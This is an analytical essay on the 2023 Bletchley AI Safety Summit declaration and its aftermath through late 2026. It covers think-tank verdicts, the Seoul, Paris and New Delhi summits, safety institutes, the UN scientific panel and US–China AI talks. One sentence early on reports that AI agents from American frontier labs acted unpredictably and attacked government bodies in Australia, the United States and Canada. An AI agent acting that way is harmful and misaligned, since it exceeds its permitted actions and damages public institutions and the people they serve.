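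It is less clear whether those priorities did any damage. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day of the summit, feared that hype about extinction could divert effort from practical AI risks. He drew a parallel with governments' earlier efforts to prevent a "Cyber 9/11", a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent. They gave less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data and disrupt public services every day.

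The comparison works only if the dramatic AI risks also stay remote, and some have not. Breese noted that by October 2026 there were growing reports that AI agents from American frontier labs had acted unpredictably and attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The Declaration's signatories had been particularly worried about cybersecurity and loss of control. In 2023 Davies and Birtwistle called such challenges "speculative", which no longer fits all of them. But the older harms remain, and Breese described British legislators as still caught between the two.

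Before the summit, Ada's Birtwistle told Tech Monitor that pre-release testing could help with hypothetical risks "while also keeping people safe in the here-and-now". If that is right, whether testing is required matters more than which risks get priority.

### Csernatoni on "summit pageantry"

In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024), a fellow at Carnegie Europe, concentrated on the lack of binding rules. Csernatoni used "summit pageantry" to mean high-profile meetings where leaders discuss AI but often produce only symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments. All this activity risks hiding the absence of rules. Only three of the article's twenty examples of AI governance initiatives are listed under laws and binding regulations.

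Csernatoni argued that companies can "pick and choose which guidelines to follow" because there are so many voluntary norms and nobody to enforce them. This fits the codes of conduct that the G7, the White House and Canada each drew up for developers, but it fits the Declaration less well, because the Declaration has hardly any guidelines specific enough for a company to choose between. In the Declaration, governments promised to act "as appropriate", which let them decide for themselves what to do.

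Csernatoni called Bletchley an "important first step", but noted that the Declaration did not aim to deliver the rules needed to pause frontier development while people assessed the risks. That is a much higher standard than Ada's, which was that regulators should be able to block particular releases. Csernatoni also did not share the complaint that the Declaration focused on the wrong risks, and worried that the coming Paris summit would neglect safety in favour of economic growth.

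Cuéllar, Carnegie's president, had called the same summit a major breakthrough. Carnegie can publish both views because, according to the disclaimer below Csernatoni's article, each is its author's own. Cuéllar and Csernatoni also disagree less than they seem to, because Cuéllar based much of his praise on a testing commitment that most of the 28 governments had not made.

Csernatoni contrasted the declaration with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding international treaty on AI. On paper, the convention meets both complaints because it creates legal duties and covers rights that existing systems can violate. But Csernatoni found it weak too, with few obligations, vague language and no robust way to report on compliance or enforce it. Of the three measures of legalization, it does well only on obligation.

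The Council of Europe's AI convention has progressed slowly since it opened for signature in September 2024. Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that it needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026. In October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed signatures from twenty states and the EU, but no other ratification and no date of entry into force. Britain and the United States signed on the first day, but the convention does not yet bind them. China, India and Brazil, which all joined the Bletchley Declaration, have not signed the convention.

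The convention also gives each government some choice over how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply its principles to companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The Bletchley signatories used the same phrase for what developers should do beyond testing and evaluations.

All this supports the policymaker who told Frank that binding rules were not near, so shared principles had to come first. That argument addresses the complaint about missing duties, but not the one about the wrong risks. It was made about the G7's code of conduct, but it is if anything stronger for Bletchley. A treaty without China is still not in force after two years, so one with China could hardly have been agreed in November 2023. The argument doesn't excuse the Declaration's vagueness, though, because principles can be precise without being binding,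 as the American-led declaration on military AI showed.

### The Lowy Institute's harsher reading

The harshest of these verdicts came from the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney. Its commentary *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit* calls the Declaration "at best, a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes". On this reading, the Declaration's only commitment is to work together towards safe AI, and it adds no new mechanism for doing so. The breadth of agreement was not new either, because all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021.

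The count is unfair, since the governments made four resolutions, though the other three are just as soft. The point about UNESCO is better, because it undercuts any claim that Bletchley was the first time so many countries had agreed on AI. But UNESCO's recommendation isn't binding either, and Csernatoni describes it as emphasising human rights, fairness and transparency, not the catastrophic misuse and loss of control that worried the Bletchley signatories. The recommendation therefore also weakens the complaint that Bletchley focused on the wrong risks, because if nearly every government had already endorsed a text on the familiar harms, there was a case for spending two days on the less familiar ones.

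The Lowy Institute piece was more positive about the separate testing agreement, which "could have more substance" if companies genuinely cooperated. Ada's account of the next six months suggests that most companies did not do so at first.

Martin conceded that the Declaration was thin on detail, but thought critics were comparing it with something that had never been on offer. "The alternative was not a better summit", Martin wrote, but no event at all, because Britain had not won the right to host it as a city wins the Olympics. Martin thought the word "summit" may have been a mistake, since it made people expect exhausted leaders haggling over a binding text until four in the morning. Martin saw Bletchley as more of a conference, valuable because it started a conversation and set deadlines, which make bureaucracies act.

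This is a fair reply to anyone who expected a treaty and complained about missing duties. It is a weaker reply to Ada, which mainly wanted national laws. Britain did not need a summit, or the agreement of China or anyone else, to require its own developers to test their models. Martin partly agreed with the critics on the choice of risks.

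## Assessments that made success depend on what followed

Martin valued Bletchley for starting a conversation, but nobody could tell in November 2023 what it would lead to. Chatham House and Brookings both judged the summit by its consequences. Chatham House set tests a week before the summit opened, and Brookings checked progress a year later.

### Chatham House's four tests

Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) came out on 26 October, before the Declaration existed in public, so it contains no verdict on the text. It set four tests for the summit and for the British safety institute, which Sunak had announced that day:

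- Do countries come to share an understanding of the major risks?
- Do governments that know little about AI get help?
- Does the process give a prominent voice to the Global South and other states without much AI capacity?
- Does the momentum last, both internationally and in Britain?

Chatham House did not expect a regulatory framework, so by its standard the Declaration's lack of duties was not a failure. AI was developing faster than efforts to regulate it, and the United States and China were competing to lead. Private companies were doing most of the work, unlike in the early days of nuclear power or space travel, so any rules would have to bind them too. International institutions founded after 1945 were struggling even with familiar problems.

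Only the test of momentum came with a concrete sign of success, which was another AI power agreeing to host the next summit, perhaps jointly with a country that had little AI of its own. Chatham House also warned that any system of governance has to trade inclusiveness against speed. That trade-off later caused the summits a lot of trouble.

### Brookings: a fragile building block

In October 2024, Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* considered what had grown out of the summit. The "process" was mainly the new safety institutes and the links between them, along with the regular summits. The title presents this process only as a possible building block, and Brookings publishes such pieces as the views of their authors alone.

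They reasoned that the EU, the United States and China were each developing their own rules or voluntary commitments for AI, and that the Bletchley process could add a shared, largely voluntary way to assess whether a model was safe and check companies' claims about it. They added that a network of institutes could adapt faster than a formal treaty body.

The paper called the AI safety institutes the most concrete outcome so far. Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France had each set one up. The British institute had released free software for testing models, and the American one had signed research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. But none was a regulator, and they had not agreed on how much risk was too much.

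Brookings was less impressed by the promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. It found them vaguer than those the White House had obtained in 2023 and the G7's code of conduct, which the piece attributes to the OECD. Those earlier texts had specific provisions on red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), watermarks for AI-generated content, and transparency reports. The Seoul promises went further in one respect, because companies agreed to define a level of risk they would treat as intolerable.

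The authors thought the process "somewhat fragile" because it depended on governments that might lose interest. The American election was weeks away, and nobody knew how a second Trump administration would regard the process or China's part in it. They also thought it would be hard to keep the summits focused on safety. The next summit, four months later, showed that they were right to worry about the American government and the focus on safety.

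### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul summit is the best evidence that Bletchley had momentum. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu and two from the United Arab Emirates, promised there to publish safety frameworks and not to deploy models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. Unlike the Declaration, this promise would have ruled out releasing a frontier model without assessing its risks.

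The companies have kept the promise unevenly. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found in 2026 that several still had not published a framework. China attended but did not join the declaration. Brookings thought the reason was unclear, but suggested that China might have seen the text as promoting a Western view of AI governance. Beijing may have used Zhipu's signature to try out the commitments without making any itself.

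France hosted the next summit in Paris in February 2025, renamed it the AI Action Summit and centred it on investment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers put the discussion of the new International AI Safety Report in a back room and that sessions on company safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city.

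The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement, apparently for different reasons. The British government objected that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. Many observers attributed the American refusal to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety." Britain was therefore objecting, at least in part, that the statement left out too much of Bletchley's agenda, while the United States was abandoning that agenda.

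The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was far bigger, with delegates from more than 100 countries. More than 80 countries signed its declaration, almost three times as many as at Bletchley, but IAPS found no reference to frontier AI in it. Companies made new commitments to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in different languages, but these were much milder than the commitments made at Seoul. The American delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI.

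The summit series began with frontier AI, but the New Delhi summit's declaration left it out. This did not breach the Bletchley Declaration's loose promise to "intensify and sustain" cooperation on frontier risks, and some of that cooperation continued elsewhere.

The New Delhi summit did better on Chatham House's third test because it was the first of the four summits to be held in the Global South. Cuéllar, who has attended all four, argued in the Carnegie India podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (Singh and Cuéllar, 2026) that countries will not have a global conversation about risk unless it also covers the benefits they hope for.

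The United Nations' consultations before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, offer some support for this. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in the Brookings briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments ranked building up their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A summit that gives more governments a say will probably spend less time on catastrophic risk.

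Even so, New Delhi may not have given the Global South much influence. In a closed discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, more than one participant thought the UN meeting, with all 193 member states, was the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance.

Bletchley easily passed the test of momentum, if momentum means that governments keep meeting. The next summit in the series is in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) lists its two priorities as the use of AI for innovation and social progress, and the reliable and responsible development of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the Swiss preparations.

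### The institutes and the scientific report

The safety institutes have lasted better than the summits' original agenda. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in a network. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cuéllar had thought the Trump administration might dismantle it, but he thinks it is still a "top-notch" source of expertise on testing frontier models. In May 2026 the center announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

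This testing remains voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but it expressly ruled out compulsory licensing or approval, so it would not stop a company from releasing an untested frontier model. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not directly mention testing, and that it is unclear whether the access will connect with the American institute's evaluations.

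The institutes have also helped only some of the governments that Chatham House had in mind. All seven countries on Brookings' list are rich, though Cuéllar mentions early efforts in India. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration but are not on the list. Even the British institute, one of the strongest, is small compared with the companies it tests. In a Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) calculate that the institute's initial £100 million over two years was less than major labs spend in a week.

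The scientific report is the main evidence on whether countries now share an understanding of the risks. Bengio's group published its first full report in January 2025, and Wiggin, a law firm, noted a second in 2026. But by February 2026 the United States was not backing the project, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026). That is a serious loss for an effort to give governments common facts, because most of the leading developers are American.

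The United Nations has since created a 40-member scientific panel of its own, with Bengio as one of its two chairs. The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought views of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because of the two reports. Chatham House had imagined in 2023 that the British safety institute might lead to an AI counterpart of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The UN panel is closer to that model than any national institute is.

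So experts increasingly agree on the risks, but their agreement hasn't settled what governments are willing to sign.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

While the summits moved away from frontier risks, the American and Chinese governments began to discuss them directly. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it would next meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The two governments also agreed to set up the alert channel for AI incidents that they had proposed, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

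On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not joined the Bletchley statement on such testing. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is weak evidence of a new commitment, because BigGo is a news aggregator and the phrase could cover almost anything. The incident channel is more useful than anything the two countries agreed at Bletchley, if they use it.

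The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, as it had before Bletchley. The two governments have evidently learned to discuss AI safety while they compete.

### What the Declaration caused

One standard for judging the Declaration's effect is whether governments or companies would probably have acted differently if the summit had taken place without a declaration. This is stricter than crediting the Declaration with everything that came after it. By this standard, most of the results can't be credited to the Declaration, because they came out of the same summit or the same period, or merely followed it.

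| Result | Where it came from | The Declaration's role |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit (2024) | Plans announced at Bletchley for further summits | Accompanied it; the text recorded the plan to meet |
| British and American institutes (2023) | National decisions made around the time of the summit | Accompanied them |
| Scientific report (from 2024) | A separate decision on 2 November 2023 | Accompanied it |
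| Companies' safety commitments (2024) | The Seoul summit | Preceded them, and may have helped |
| Network of institutes (2024) | A statement by ten countries and the EU at Seoul | Preceded it, and probably helped |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue (2026) | A UN agreement of 2024 and a General Assembly resolution | Preceded them |
| US–China incident channel (2026) | Direct talks between the two governments | Preceded it |

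The network of institutes is the result that the Declaration most plausibly helped cause. The signatories had resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and six months later some of them agreed to create one. But this group had ten countries and the EU, the same size as the group behind the testing statement at Bletchley. Governments that had or wanted institutes also had good reasons to link them without a declaration.

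The companies' commitments are harder to attribute to the Declaration. Its signatories had placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers, which may have made it awkward for companies to promise nothing at the next summit. Cuéllar's simpler explanation is that the companies wanted the public to trust their products, because people adopt a technology faster when they think it is safe.

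In January 2025, researchers led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave a different explanation. According to IAPS's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, they credited the summits' format and regular schedule with producing the Declaration, the Seoul commitments and the scientific report. This view treats the Declaration as one product of the summits rather than the cause of the later results. It is more convincing because each result needed a deadline for officials to have something to announce, and a summit sets one whether or not the previous summit ended with a declaration.

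The Declaration could still have made it normal for ministers to talk about catastrophic harm from AI, which would leave little evidence. If so, the effect was weak, since France, a signatory, sidelined the subject 15 months later.

### How the later judgements differ

Chatham House returned to the subject in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. It thought each summit since Bletchley had "pushed the needle forward", but that limited, non-binding efforts seemed small compared with the speed of AI development. It now placed more hope in smaller expert or regional gatherings, which could work out technical standards or "red lines" for unacceptable risks and then bring them to larger meetings.

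Chatham House's 2026 position on momentum extends its 2023 view that Bletchley was a beginning, but its position on inclusion is closer to a revision. In 2023 it wanted the process to give more countries a voice. By 2026 it was complaining that membership had "bloated" and that overcrowding would prevent progress. It still wanted diverse views in smaller meetings, but it did not explain who would choose the participants.

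The paper by Wilkinson and colleagues, published a month later, is a much bigger change. They argue that conflicting interests, rather than a lack of foresight, have kept governments from coordinating. In their view, the United States has little reason to constrain its own industry by treaty, China cannot accept inspections that would expose confidential model weights, and other countries would rather have access to the technology than restrict it. They conclude that "better-designed summits" will not fix this, so binding rules may have to wait for a crisis.

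A crisis could help by making inaction worse for governments than cooperation. It concentrates attention and authority, and briefly weakens those who would normally block an agreement. The Chernobyl disaster led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had prevented, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks. But Wilkinson and colleagues also treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and concede that many crises change nothing. Governments do best when they already have institutions and technical expertise to draw on. The paper therefore recommends that they draft treaties in advance, agree on red lines, open diplomatic back-channels and give safety institutes formal powers to respond to a crisis.

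This argument lowers the value of Bletchley as a step towards a treaty but raises the value of the institutions that came out of the same summit, since they would be available in an emergency. It is also hard to disprove, because the absence of a binding agreement could mean only that the crisis was not bad enough. The paper was too pessimistic in describing US–China competition as having brought discussions of global AI governance "to a standstill", since within six months the two governments had agreed on an incident channel much like the back-channels it recommended. Its main claim stands for now because they have not agreed to any binding limits.

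Cuéllar remained more optimistic in April 2026, saying he would rather live in a world with these summits than without them. He said the period since Bletchley had produced the network of institutes, the UN panel, companies' plans for managing risk, and transparency laws in New York and California. He called the Seoul commitments "a good start" but complained that companies often promise testing without specifying which tests they will run, who will check them, or what they will publish.

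That mostly extends his 2023 assessment but revises it in an important way. His 2023 praise rested partly on a testing commitment that most of the governments had not made. When asked in 2026 what remained undone, he asked whether every frontier model with dangerous capabilities gets tested before deployment and answered, "No, we are not there yet." He now credits Bletchley with putting AI on the global agenda, which is a smaller claim than a breakthrough on testing and much easier to defend.

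He also compared the summits to the long diplomacy behind the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Such diplomacy does involve many meetings that produce little, and the Protocol shows that it can eventually lead to a binding and precise treaty. The AI summits have not produced anything like that, and the comparison does not show that they will.

In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) published the most practical of these later assessments, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford Martin briefing that updates the January 2025 memo. They welcomed the growth in participation and the announcement of hosts through 2028. But they thought the series had less effect on policy because each host still sets its own agenda and there is only an ad hoc secretariat. They again recommended a permanent secretariat, coordinated agendas, separate technical meetings, and two tracks of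 participation, so that a bigger public event would not crowd out work on frontier AI. Bengio is a co-author, so the briefing is partly an insider's plan for reform.

Velasco and colleagues extend the earlier memo, but they disagree with Wilkinson and colleagues about how much good organisation can achieve. The record partly supports both sides. France and India could change the subject because nobody else controlled the agenda. A permanent secretariat might have kept frontier AI on the agenda in Paris and New Delhi, but it could not have made the Trump administration sign.
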